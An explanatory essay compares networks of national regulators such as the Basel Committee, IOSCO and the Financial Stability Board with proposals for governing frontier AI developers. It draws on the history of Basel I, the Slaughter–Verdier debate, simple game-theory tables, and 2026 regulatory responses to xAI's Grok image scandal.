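# Networks of National Regulators, Such as the Basel Committee, as a Model for Governing Frontier AI Developers

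## How networks of national regulators work

A network of national regulators is a standing group of government agencies from different countries that oversee the same kind of firm and agree on common rules for it. Bank supervisors have worked this way since the 1970s, and securities and insurance regulators have their own networks. No treaty binds the members to these rules. Each member applies them to private companies under its own country's law. The best-known network is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors set minimum standards for banks, above all for the capital they hold against losses. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, also do business across borders, while the agencies that might oversee them are national. Whether a network could also govern these companies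 depends in part on how existing networks work and who inside them can stop or weaken a rule.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye formulated the idea academically in a 1974 article on "transgovernmental relations", or direct dealings between agencies of different governments. Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, says later legal scholars drew on that article. Ahdieh describes a transgovernmental network as an informal group of mid-level national officials who meet to develop nonbinding norms for a specialised field. Such a network falls somewhere between a treaty-based organisation and a one-off deal between states.

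Lawyers call such norms soft law, meaning written standards that states or agencies agree to follow but that have no legal force until a country puts them into its national law. One example is the Basel Committee's 1988 agreement on bank capital, which twelve countries negotiated. More than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, according to Quillin, although it had no enforcement mechanism.

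A treaty organisation differs from a network of regulators because states bind themselves in law when they create it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for instance, rests on Articles of Agreement that date from 1945. An industry body consists of firms or speaks for them. Banks that trade derivatives with one another use a standard contract from their trade association, the ISDA Master Agreement. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024) classes such contracts separately from the agreements that regulators make to keep the financial system stable. In a state-owned enterprise, the government controls the firm from within. *Varieties of Regulation* (Prabhakar, 2013) gives the example of French banks in the 1980s, when an arm of the finance ministry ran Crédit Agricole and the state held large stakes in three other big banks. France still sat on the Basel Committee. A network neither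 requires its members' governments to own the firms nor forbids it, though ownership can affect what a member wants. French banks had a state guarantee and very little capital, and French officials argued for a lenient standard.

### From the bank failures of 1974 to the 1988 Accord

In June 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, failed, and the West German authorities ordered its liquidation. Herstatt had already struck foreign exchange deals with other banks, and its closure left them without the dollars it owed, as *The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II* (2007) recounts. Franklin National Bank in the United States collapsed the same year. The two failures exposed poor supervision of banks' business abroad, according to the *History* published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks in Basel. At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the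 Group of Ten (G10), a club of large industrial economies, created the Basel Committee. European supervisors had already formed a smaller group that could serve as a model, the Groupe de Contact, and Prabhakar reports that officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, pressed for a wider forum once they learned of it.

The delegates were senior officials, one rank below the governors. Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, puts their number at 127 between 1975 and the end of 1987. About half worked in supervision and half in the foreign exchange departments of central banks. They had real authority at home, but in Basel they acted as technical experts for the governors. Turnover varied by country, with Canada sending four delegates over the whole period and the United States and Japan sending 22 each.

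The governors' first specific request was for the Committee to explore an early warning system for international financial crises. The subject was on the agenda of all five meetings in 1975, but Goodhart (2011), in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, found that the members were unwilling to set one up. They did agree on the "Concordat" of 1975, which set out how the authorities in a bank's home country and in the host country should share responsibility for its foreign branches, subsidiaries and joint ventures. According to the Committee's own history, the aim was that no bank office should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. Such an agreement requires little of most members. A common minimum for capital was harder to agree on, since it would raise costs for some countries' banks but not others'.

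A bank's capital is the money that can absorb its losses. Its capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets weighted more heavily. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, shows why one country hesitates to raise the ratio alone. In his example, two banks each hold $100 in assets, Bank A with $5 of capital and Bank B with $2.50, and both banks' shareholders want a 50 percent return on that capital. Bank A must earn $2.50 on its assets and Bank B only $1.25, so Bank B can charge its customers less. A government that wants its banks to win business abroad therefore has a reason to let them hold less capital, which Kapstein calls "competitive deregulation". But the damage from a bank failure spreads to other countries. Hernández de Cos (2022), in *International cooperation in a world of digitalisation*, a speech he gave as the Committee's chair, concluded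 that countries acting separately can invest too little in financial stability, and that an open financial system needs global standards.

Banks could also avoid a rule without leaving the country, through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or relabelling an activity so that a weaker rule applies. For example, a bank that guarantees a customer's debt bears much the same credit risk as a bank that lends the money. But the guarantee stays off the balance sheet, so the bank does not have to hold capital against it under a rule that counts only balance-sheet assets. Such off-balance-sheet business was growing fast by the mid-1980s.

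For years the Committee made little headway on capital. Its chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, wrote in March 1984 that he did not expect the work to be easy or quick. Days later Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked the governors to give the work new impetus. Prabhakar argues that Volcker's reasons were largely domestic. The Reagan administration was considering taking away most of the Federal Reserve's powers over banks, and two rival US agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, did not share its wish for capital rules based on risk. With an international standard in place, those agencies would have to accept it or embarrass the United States abroad. A treaty would have served this purpose badly because it would have required slow negotiations, a role for the State Department and a vote in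 the legislature.

In January 1986 the Federal Reserve proposed risk-based rules for US banks, which replied that the rules would handicap them against foreign competitors. That September the Federal Reserve's chairman, Paul Volcker, raised the matter with Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, over dinner at Leigh-Pemberton's home. On 8 January 1987 the US and UK authorities announced a joint system for measuring capital and a single published minimum for all banks in both countries. The system covered guarantees at their full amount. *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* (Lichtenstein, 1988) presents these steps as the regulators' answer to the banks' complaint. In its notice announcing the deal, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the Bank of England said it hoped the rest of the G10, "notably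 Japan", would follow.

The Basel Committee published a proposal in December 1987, and in July 1988 the G10 governors approved the Basel Capital Accord, which required banks to reach a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent by the end of 1992.

Scholars disagree about how far the bilateral deal forced this outcome. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that agreement came only after the United States used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping the status quo. Kapstein also credits American and British leadership, but alongside market pressures and a growing shared understanding of the risks. One reason to doubt that the deal was pure coercion is that, according to Lichtenstein, US regulators delayed their own final rules until more countries had joined, because they accepted that the new standard would be hard to apply while Japanese and continental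 European banks stayed outside it. The deal made a common standard much more likely but did not settle its content. Prabhakar shows that Germany, which had opposed the Anglo-American definition of capital, won much of that argument.

### One standard, from working group to bank

The definition of capital is a useful example of the Committee's procedure. Shareholders' money absorbs losses while a bank is still running. Subordinated debt, a loan that the bank repays only after paying its other creditors, absorbs losses mainly when the bank fails. A bank that may count both as capital can meet the 8 percent minimum more cheaply, so the definition matters as much as the percentage.

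The Basel Committee relies only on its members' commitments. Under its *Charter*, it has no formal authority over them and its decisions have no legal force. Members agree to help develop the standards, implement them in their own jurisdictions by a date the Committee sets, and undergo reviews of that implementation. They also agree to promote global financial stability and "not solely national interests" when making decisions, and to keep improving their own supervision. The Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Their representatives generally meet three times a year, and each should be senior enough to commit their institution.

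Working groups of experts from the member agencies draft the standards. In the early 1980s Frederick Dahl of the Federal Reserve led a group on capital with members from Belgium, France, Germany and Britain. By the autumn of 1983 they had agreed on what made up the best-quality capital but could not agree whether to count anything else as capital. John Hawke, a former US member of the Committee, told Prabhakar that the real structuring takes place in the working groups, and that by the time a text reached the full Committee "the die had been cast". The agencies with experts in a group therefore have the first and perhaps the best chance to weaken a standard. Any of them can also block it, because the groups decide unanimously and drop matters on which their members cannot agree.

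The Committee then puts the draft out for public comment, as its charter now requires for every standard. The comment period is normally 90 days, and the Committee publishes the replies unless a respondent asks for confidentiality. Its consultative paper on the Accord, issued in December 1987, included members' important minority views. Commenters cannot veto a draft, but they can persuade members to soften it, and banks have the strongest reason to try. An article from the IMF (1996) gave three main causes for the Committee's success: it took care to involve the banking industry, it left enforcement to national authorities, and its membership had stayed small.

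The full Committee decides by consensus, so each member holds a veto, though few have used it. Members rarely vote. In Hawke's account, they go round the table, mostly reading prepared statements, and the chairman sums up. Goodhart, as quoted by Prabhakar, found from the Committee's records that the smaller countries disliked taking a minority position and that the Japanese delegates, who changed often, usually stayed quiet.

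German officials behaved otherwise. German law counted only shareholders' equity and retained earnings as capital, the strictest definition in the G10, while the American and British authorities wanted to count several weaker forms. At a meeting in Gerzensee, Switzerland, in April 1987 the Americans and British moved toward a definition that European Community officials had been negotiating in Brussels. More concessions followed:

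- At least half of a bank's capital had to be "core" capital, meaning equity and disclosed reserves.
- Subordinated debt could count only up to half the amount of core capital.
- Japanese banks could count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings. Japan had asked for as much as 70 percent, and German negotiators were ready to suspend the talks over it.
- German mortgage bonds received a low risk weight, which meant that banks needed little capital to hold them.

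Even then Germany agreed only not to block the text, on condition that it recorded Germany's preference for a stricter definition. The result was laxer than German law and stricter than what Britain and the United States had proposed. Prabhakar takes this as evidence that a consensus rule favours whichever member is most content with the status quo, even against the countries with the two largest financial centres. His evidence on the definition of capital is strong, since the successive drafts show which members changed their positions. It does less to explain why Germany accepted a standard at all. Once the members agree on a standard, it goes to the central bank governors and heads of supervision, who could send it back but in practice do not.

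National authorities must next write the standard into law, which gives a say to people who are not on the Committee. The Committee expects each member to use its ordinary rule-making process and, where it cannot copy the text exactly, to seek "the greatest possible equivalence". A legislature, finance ministry or rival agency can delay or weaken the standard at this stage, and the other members cannot prevent this. National authorities can also add to the standard, because Basel standards are minimums. The FDIC accepted the 1988 Accord for the sake of harmony among US agencies, according to its former chairman William Isaac, but insisted on a second, cruder ratio that ignores differences in risk. In Europe, the Accord became the basis for two directives that bound every Community member, including Germany. This step requires an agency that can make rules or get them made, which most AI safety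 institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, cannot do on their own authority.

A supervisor then applies the rule to a particular bank. In 1988 Deutsche Bank had equity capital of 5.9 percent, Dresdner Bank 4.8 percent and Commerzbank 4.3 percent. If those figures were measured by the Accord's method, all three banks already exceeded the required 4 percent of core capital. Deutsche Bank would have needed another 2.1 percentage points to reach 8 percent, and it could now use kinds of capital that German rules had not previously recognised. Supervisors also have discretion over individual firms. Under the US–British proposal of 1987, they were to set a confidential minimum for each bank, which they expected to be well above the published figure in most cases. A supervisor who sets that minimum too low, or overlooks a shortfall, can weaken a standard without changing its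 text, and foreign regulators might never find out.

Peer review is meant to catch at least the failures that are visible in national rules. The 1988 Accord had no such mechanism, and the Committee did no more than issue a statement in 1993 that the G10 countries' internationally active banks were meeting the minimum. Since 2012 it has published regular reports on which members have adopted its standards, and teams drawn from the membership have examined national rules for departures from the agreed text. By 2016 these teams had covered every member's capital rules, and many members had made corrections during the reviews. A government can still ignore the findings, because the Committee cannot fine it or overrule its law.

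Governments also have a stronger tool outside the network. A regulator can make market access, meaning permission to sell or operate in a country, conditional on meeting a standard. The European Union did this with hedge funds. In 2010 France pushed through binding EU rules for fund managers against British opposition. American managers who wanted access to European markets faced the rules too, without any network having to reach consensus. New York alone was home to 118 managers with at least $1 billion each.

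### Securities regulators, the Financial Stability Board and aviation

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the network of agencies that regulate securities markets. Its members have produced common principles and a Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, under which they help one another with enforcement. IOSCO and the Basel Committee also agreed on rules in 2005 for the securities that banks trade. *A Paradigm of Global Financial Regulation* (Zaring, 2014) describes regulators' progress before the 2008 financial crisis as quick for banks, moderate for capital markets and very slow for insurers, and suggests this may be because the three sets of regulators spent so little time talking to each other.

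Securities regulation also offers an example of mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's approval or oversight in place of its own full check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has pursued arrangements with selected countries under which, as Ahdieh explains, it would accept the foreign country's regulatory regime as a substitute for imposing US rules. The two sets of rules need not be identical, but the Commission has to trust the foreign regulator to enforce its own rules.

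The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the other financial networks, and Zaring calls it a "network of networks". It grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which governments set up after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. In 2009 the G20, the group of leaders and finance ministers from the largest economies, turned the Forum into the FSB and gave it a broader mandate. Its members include the Basel Committee, IOSCO, the insurance supervisors, the IMF and the World Bank. Countries send a central bank governor, the head or deputy head of their main supervisory agency and a deputy finance minister. The FSB watches for threats to the financial system, reviews how members carry out agreed reforms and reports to the G20. This connects work that used to belong to technical officials with elected leaders and the leaders of some states that are not democracies. Like the networks it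 coordinates, the FSB has little legal force. It acts only by consensus, and its charter says it creates no legal rights or obligations.

Aviation regulators cooperate partly under a treaty and partly through arrangements they have built on top of it. The treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, established the International Civil Aviation Organization, now a United Nations agency. It requires member governments to recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness for individual aircraft, provided that the certificates meet the organisation's minimum standards. Approving a new aircraft design takes further cooperation, because one country's authority examines the design in depth and authorities elsewhere decide how much of that work to repeat. National authorities manage this through bilateral agreements and informal groups, including one in which the certification authorities of the United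 States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil coordinate their procedures. Because this cooperation rests on a treaty, aviation is weaker evidence than banking for what regulators can achieve without one.

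## The case for governing AI developers through a network of regulators

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, made the best-known general argument for networks of regulators, and the proposals for AI share much of its reasoning. In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) describes a "globalisation paradox". Markets, crime and environmental damage cross borders, so people need rules that do too, but a world government would hold coercive power too far from the people it governed. Slaughter doubts that any known form of democracy could control it. She argues that networks of national officials can perform many functions of a world government "without the form". They avoid the problem of distant power because each official keeps an ordinary post at home and remains answerable there, though how answerable is disputed.

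Officials in a network can only inform and persuade one another, and a member that breaks its word loses standing with the rest. At home, the same officials can write rules, inspect companies and punish violations, so a regulator persuaded at a meeting can act without waiting for a treaty. Slaughter also expects better results because the specialists who will carry out a rule help to write it, whereas governments that sign a treaty often work out afterwards how to apply it. An AI agency with no legal powers at home, however, could only try to persuade its own companies.

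The US Securities and Exchange Commission found a partial answer to that problem. It began approaching foreign agencies in the early 1980s, signed many memoranda of understanding with them and eventually trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year in American methods. If a foreign agency lacked the legal power to adopt those methods, the Commission generally asked it to seek legislation.

The legal scholar Kal Raustiala studied this kind of influence among securities, antitrust and environmental regulators in 2002. According to Slaughter, he found that networks spread rules from stronger states to weaker ones, allowed cooperation that would not otherwise have happened and helped weak states meet their international obligations. Raustiala sees networks as a complement to treaties, since countries whose rules have already converged can more easily reach a formal agreement. Networks can also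 help regulators cooperate when countries cannot agree on a treaty. After negotiations on a competition treaty had repeatedly stalled, a senior US official proposed an International Competition Network, which regulators from more than 65 states joined. Rules converged most where one regulator dominated, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did in securities. It is hard to name an AI regulator with comparable standing.

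Slaughter admits that the evidence for these effects is clusters of examples, which cannot support her claims systematically. She was more confident in the 1990s when, as she recalled in strategy+business, she described networks as "a kind of panacea" that would make new international organisations unnecessary.

Pierre-Hugues Verdier, another legal scholar, objected in 2009 that networks cannot make their members do anything unpalatable. David Zaring replied in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, that critics should ask whether networks fail more often than other international institutions do. States also break treaties, and some of the bodies with the most member states, such as the United Nations, have often been inactive, although Zaring made an exception for the World Trade Organization. He also defended networks that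 only solve coordination problems, in which every party gains if all of them settle on the same rule. He argued that such a network is no more a failure than a contract is, since the parties to a contract also expect to gain. But he gave networks only qualified support, because a specialised network cannot trade a concession on antitrust for one on accounting, and because the Basel Committee had done almost nothing about the financial crisis then under way.

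Zaring's test is fair, but his defence of coordination is strongest when members want the same thing. AI regulators could probably agree on a common form for reporting incidents, since each would learn from the others' reports. They would probably find it harder to agree on a rule that delayed a new model, because the developer's home country would lose more than the others.

Another argument for networks is that agencies can deal with each other far more easily than governments can conclude a treaty, as Zaring (2013) points out in *Sovereignty Mismatch and the New Administrative Law*. In data privacy, for example, the US Department of Commerce consulted European regulators and designed a "safe harbor" under which companies such as Google could promise more protection than American law required. The European Union accepted the promise in place of its own checks. This spared both sides a treaty,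 but the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement in 2015. Zaring also warned that such deals bypass the public comment and court review that American law expects of domestic rules.

### A stability board for AI

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) applied the financial model to AI in August 2023. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman led the developer Inflection AI at the time. They argue that AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because one dangerous model could do damage everywhere. In climate policy, by contrast, every country's effort adds to the total. They want governments to find and limit risks to global stability before harm occurs, without stifling innovation, an approach they call "technoprudentialism".

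One proposed body is a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Its membership is loosely defined. Technical experts would run it, with support from national regulators and international standard-setters. Companies would help to make rules and would sign agreements, but states would keep a final veto. According to Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), the board would assess weaknesses that could threaten geopolitical stability, coordinate the response of national and global authorities, and react when a disruption occurs.

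The board would also deal directly with the largest AI companies. Bremmer and Suleyman compare these companies to systemically important banks, whose failure could cause others to fail. They expect a single channel of contact between a global body and each company to speed up crisis management and to stop companies from sheltering behind their home country's law.

The boldest part of the plan would let the board take down an extremely dangerous open model, which anyone could otherwise download, or direct national authorities to do so. The board copies the FSB, a financial network whose decisions are not binding, so governments would have to give the board a power that the FSB lacks. Even then, a takedown might come too late. Bremmer and Suleyman note that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked within days of its release, and that governments can do little to stop models from spreading after training.

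Bremmer and Suleyman assign the rivalry between the United States and China to a separate regime modelled on arms control, rather than to the board, and propose a third, scientific body to establish the facts. This makes the board more plausible, since it would not have to settle the hardest conflict. But the plan is in some tension with Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), which holds that financial stability bodies work largely above geopolitics and that AI governance could do the same. Bremmer and Suleyman write that both governments regard AI as a contest only one of them can win.

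In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, told the Financial Times (2024) that leaders should use financial regulation as a blueprint for tackling AI and climate change. He said supervisors had kept the financial system stable through a pandemic and two wars, and he called their cooperation "really remarkable". In remarks quoted in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation* (Prakash, 2024), he added that other fields had nothing similar and could learn from the experience. His call did not include a design for an AI body, and he acknowledged that common agreements were becoming harder to reach.

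His later account of Basel better shows what AI regulators might copy. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, a speech he gave as head of the BIS, Hernández de Cos (2026) counts a common minimum among Basel's strengths. He reports that large international banks now hold core capital equal to 14.3 percent of their risk-weighted assets, up from less than 10 percent in 2011, and credits the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. A similar minimum for AI would let a cautious country demand more testing than the network requires. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, draws on the same reforms for an early warning system covering the whole AI sector.

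### The Grok images and Bennett's proposal

In January 2026, regulators around the world faced the same AI product at the same time. Users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs without the women's consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that Grok had produced more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including over 23,000 that appeared to show children. Jahangir (*Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*, 2026) counted at least eight countries that had taken action against X or Grok's developer, xAI.

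| Authority | Law or power | Position on 26 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Formal investigation open since 12 January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Formal proceedings opened that day |
| Privacy Commissioner (Canada) | Federal privacy law | Investigation of X widened to include xAI |
| eSafety Commissioner (Australia) | Request for information | No formal proceedings |
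| IT ministry (India) | Threat to X's legal protections | Warning issued; officials dissatisfied with X's reply |
| Consumer and data agencies, prosecutors (Brazil) | Administrative and legal penalties | 30 days to stop the images |
| Communications regulator (Malaysia) | Blocking | Access restored after new safeguards |
| Digital ministry (Indonesia) | Blocking and registration rules | Access dependent on further changes |

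Many of these authorities already had an informal forum, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which includes Ofcom and had just published common principles for checking users' ages. But Jahangir found little sign of joint enforcement over Grok. Ofcom said cooperation continued within the limits of national law and restrictions on sharing information, and the regulators would not describe what it involved.

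In *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators*, Owen Bennett (2026), formerly Ofcom's head of international online safety, treats the episode as an argument for copying the Basel Committee. He reasons that online safety laws assume large companies will see that compliance is in their interest. But a company as rich and politically connected as xAI may decide to fight instead, which puts a single regulator in a weak position. If regulators make the same demands, the company has less room to play one off against another.

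Regulators could coordinate without agreeing on what speech to forbid. Many of the new laws regulate companies' procedures by requiring risk assessments, transparency reports and outside audits. Regulators could agree on when a company must assess a risk, how they will judge the assessment, and what they will require if it falls short. A company would then be closer to satisfying the other regulators once it satisfied one, and could expect trouble from them if it failed one regulator's test.

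Bennett thinks shared standards would not be enough, because the regulators often supervise the same company at the same time. In his view, they should also exchange intelligence and coordinate enforcement, which goes beyond what the Basel Committee does. Confidentiality rules make this difficult, but he notes that data protection and antitrust agencies have found ways around similar obstacles. IOSCO's memorandum on enforcement is another precedent.

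The proposal fits some of the authorities in the table better than others. Britain and the EU both require risk assessments, and Ofcom and the Commission were each examining whether X had carried them out. A common standard for risk assessments would have been less useful to Canada, which was applying privacy law, and to Malaysia, which had blocked the service.

It is also uncertain how much a forum would have changed. Grok's operators added guardrails about two weeks after the controversy began, according to Lawfare. Riedenstein, a technology policy analyst, concludes that governments acting together may force change. But the regulators in this case acted at the same time without coordinating, so the episode is better evidence that pressure from several countries can work than that a network would have increased that pressure. A forum might have brought the guardrails sooner, and its members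 could have compared what X was promising each government.

### The premises and the evidence for them

Together, these arguments rest on six premises. Events in 2026 bear on all of them.

1. National authorities have legal power over frontier developers, or can obtain it. The Grok episode supports this for harmful images on a social network. Control over the release of advanced models is less common. FSB chair Andrew Bailey told G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of such models, as Seers reported for Reuters. A network could help to spread the necessary powers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did, but an influential member would need to have them first.

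2. The same few companies face many regulators. The action against X and xAI bears this out for companies that sell to the public. It does not follow that all these regulators can see inside a developer. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

3. Companies gain from a single standard. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that common standards would reduce friction between national rules and save each regulator from having to work out safety requirements alone. The leaders of the largest laboratories gave a further reason in September 2026, when they said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Kapstein's two banks had the same difficulty, since the more cautious one lost business. But developers may want a common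 standard and still want it to be weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, an investment that depends on continued speed.

4. Regulators can agree on how to supervise even where they disagree on what to forbid. The online safety network's principles on age checks are a modest success of this kind. The members published them during the Grok controversy, and this did not lead to joint action on Grok.

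5. The developers' home governments will take part, or at least not resist. This is where the comparison with Basel is weakest. The United States and Britain had pushed for the common capital standard themselves. In January 2026 Grok kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). After Ofcom opened its investigation, the US State Department warned Britain that "nothing is off the table", as Lawfare reported.

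6. A network can begin sooner than a treaty. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty older ways of checking power, from referees to second signatures, and found that nearly all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Yet the political tensions that block treaties can also discourage regulators. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported in April that some of them doubted there would be a coordinated global response to AI. The FSB has at least taken up the subject. In his August letter Bailey asked authorities to support safe model release "on a global basis", according to the FSB, which was considering what it could do within its own mandate. That mandate covers financial stability, and Bailey's most immediate concern was cyberattacks on the financial system.

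## The case that networks fail where interests clash

Critics think regulatory networks are weakest when governments want different things, as the home countries of AI developers and other countries may. Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, accepts that regulators who deal directly with one another can solve fairly simple problems when their countries' interests converge. He expects them to do badly when a rule favours some countries over others, or when a country gains by breaking a rule that the rest keep. Verdier asked whether networks work, while much of the earlier debate was about whether they were accountable or legitimate.

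Verdier argues, in his paper and in a post on Opinio Juris with the same title, that domestic law and politics tie each regulator to domestic interests, so officials cannot simply pursue the policy that would be best for the world. Slaughter counted officials' accountability at home as a strength of networks, but Verdier thinks it is why they bargain for their own side.

Specialised regulators also have little to bargain with. Diplomats who negotiate on many subjects can compensate a country that loses on one of them. Ahdieh illustrates Verdier's point with offshore financial centres, which attract business through light regulation. Richer countries would gain if these centres adopted strict rules against securities fraud. They could share that gain by subsidising another industry there, but their securities regulators have no subsidies to offer.

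Without such trades, the members can weaken a standard until nobody objects, or the strongest states can impose the one they prefer. *Three Pathways to Global Standards* (2015) cites the American and British push for the 1988 Basel Accord as a famous case of such pressure, though the two countries did not dictate every term, since Germany prevailed on the definition of capital.

Finally, after the members have adopted a standard, a regulator under pressure from its own firms may apply it loosely, and the network can neither monitor this reliably nor punish it. Other members then have less reason to hold their own firms to the standard, and Verdier expects compliance to break down over time. He believes this happened to the 1988 Accord.

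### Coordination, distribution and enforcement

Verdier and Chris Brummer, another legal scholar, use game theory to separate the problems a network can solve from those it cannot. In the tables below, two countries choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is Country A's payoff and the second is Country B's. The numbers are illustrative.

In a coordination problem, countries want to make the same choice and do not mind which one. An example is choosing the format in which developers report safety incidents.

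| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both sides have settled on a format, neither gains by switching alone, so a meeting of regulators is enough and nobody has to police the agreement.

In a distribution problem, both countries want a common rule but each prefers a different one. Suppose A's developers already test their models one way and B's another, and switching is expensive.

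| | B adopts A's standard | B adopts its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts its own standard** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts B's standard** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Either common standard would last once both countries had adopted it, but one of them has to accept the smaller share. Country A could settle this by giving country B one of its three points, but Verdier thinks specialised regulators cannot make that kind of transfer.

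In an enforcement problem, each country does better by breaking a rule, whether or not the other follows it. The rule might, for example, delay the release of new models until they pass certain tests.

| | B enforces the delay | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces the delay** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country ends up with one point when it could have had three, and a promise to cooperate does not help, because each still gains by breaking it.

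Repetition can help countries keep the rule. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each permanently stops enforcing once it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats then gains one point in the first year and loses two in every later year. It does better by keeping the rule if it values next year's points at least a third as much as this year's. If cheating goes unnoticed for three years, that threshold rises to about 69 percent. A network that detects breaches quickly may therefore do some good even if it cannot punish anyone, provided that its members respond.

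Ahdieh objects that networks can work even in some conflicts of interest. In a distribution problem, countries prefer different standards, but each would rather adopt another's standard than have no common one. A network that leads everyone to expect a particular standard could therefore get even the countries that prefer a different one to adopt it. He grants that formal institutions may be crucial in some conflicts. His argument is persuasive for distribution problems but much less so for enforcement problems, where a country has more reason to cheat if it expects the others to comply.

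Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, later compared the theory with the record in finance. He identified five aims that states cannot achieve alone. He judged that networks largely succeeded at helping regulators supervise and enforce across borders, and at harmonising some requirements to make cross-border finance easier. He found that they did poorly at the other three, which were raising standards in countries with strong domestic resistance, keeping bank capital rules strict, and stopping states from making a crisis worse by acting alone. When an international bank fails, for example, each state often takes whatever assets it can for its own creditors.

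Verdier found that initiatives usually succeeded when regulators, the financial industry or a great power strongly supported them and the other two went along. This pattern fits his theory, although he chose the categories and did the scoring himself. He treats the 1988 Accord as a major exception. It shows that a network can sometimes agree on a costly standard, but it also means that people who want to copy Basel for AI are relying on an exception.

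### Which problem an AI race presents

The examples in the tables suggest that frontier AI presents all three problems, but a race to build stronger models mainly raises the enforcement problem, for companies as well as states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warned in 2023 that the geopolitical rewards of AI might discourage states from regulating it adequately, and noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness.

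A race can be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Ahdieh describes the stag hunt, and Brummer used it in his critique. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each then gets four points. Either can catch a hare alone for one point, but a hunter who waits for the stag after the other has left loses one point. Neither hunter wants to leave if the other will stay. With these payoffs, a hunter should wait if the other is at least 40 percent likely to do the same.

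In September 2026, the heads of the largest laboratories said that none of them could slow down alone. If they meant that each would slow down once the others did, they were describing something like a stag hunt. Their problem would then be a lack of trust and information, and Brummer accepts that networks can help with that. The problem gets harder as the number of laboratories grows. If a laboratory needs five others to slow down, and they decide independently, each of the five must be about 83 percent likely to slow down before it makes sense for that laboratory to do the same.

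The prisoner's dilemma is a better description if a government thinks a lead in AI would be decisive. That government does best by racing while its rival waits. Playing the game repeatedly does not restrain it either, because the winner of the first round may have little to fear from later ones. Bremmer and Suleyman thought Washington and Beijing both saw AI roughly this way.

But the payoffs depend partly on how dangerous governments think the models are. A government that expects to lose control of its own model has less to gain from building it first, even if it distrusts its rivals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* accepts that the major powers could share an interest in safety, but predicts that they would find it very difficult to monitor each other adequately. Better evidence of danger could therefore turn an enforcement problem into a stag hunt, in which each government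 prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the others to. A network of testing institutes could supply some of that evidence even without power over developers.

### Certifying whole countries

One alternative is to restrict trade with countries that stay outside the rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. To be certified, a country would have to oversee its developers according to international standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack argue that national and regional rules will not be enough without international coordination.

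The plan's strongest point is that it would give developers a reason to lobby their own governments for adequate supervision, because a developer in an uncertified country would lose foreign customers however careful it was. The international body would inspect national regulators, which would supervise the firms, so it would not need inspectors in every laboratory.

The enforcement table adds a trade ban, which is assumed to take two points from a country that breaks the rules while the other country enforces them. Breaking the rules then earns two points instead of four, less than the three from keeping them. If the other country does not enforce the rules, there is no ban, and breaking them still earns one point while keeping them earns none. The ban therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country does best by doing what the other does. A ban could hold a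 working system together, but a group of countries with large markets would have to start that system.

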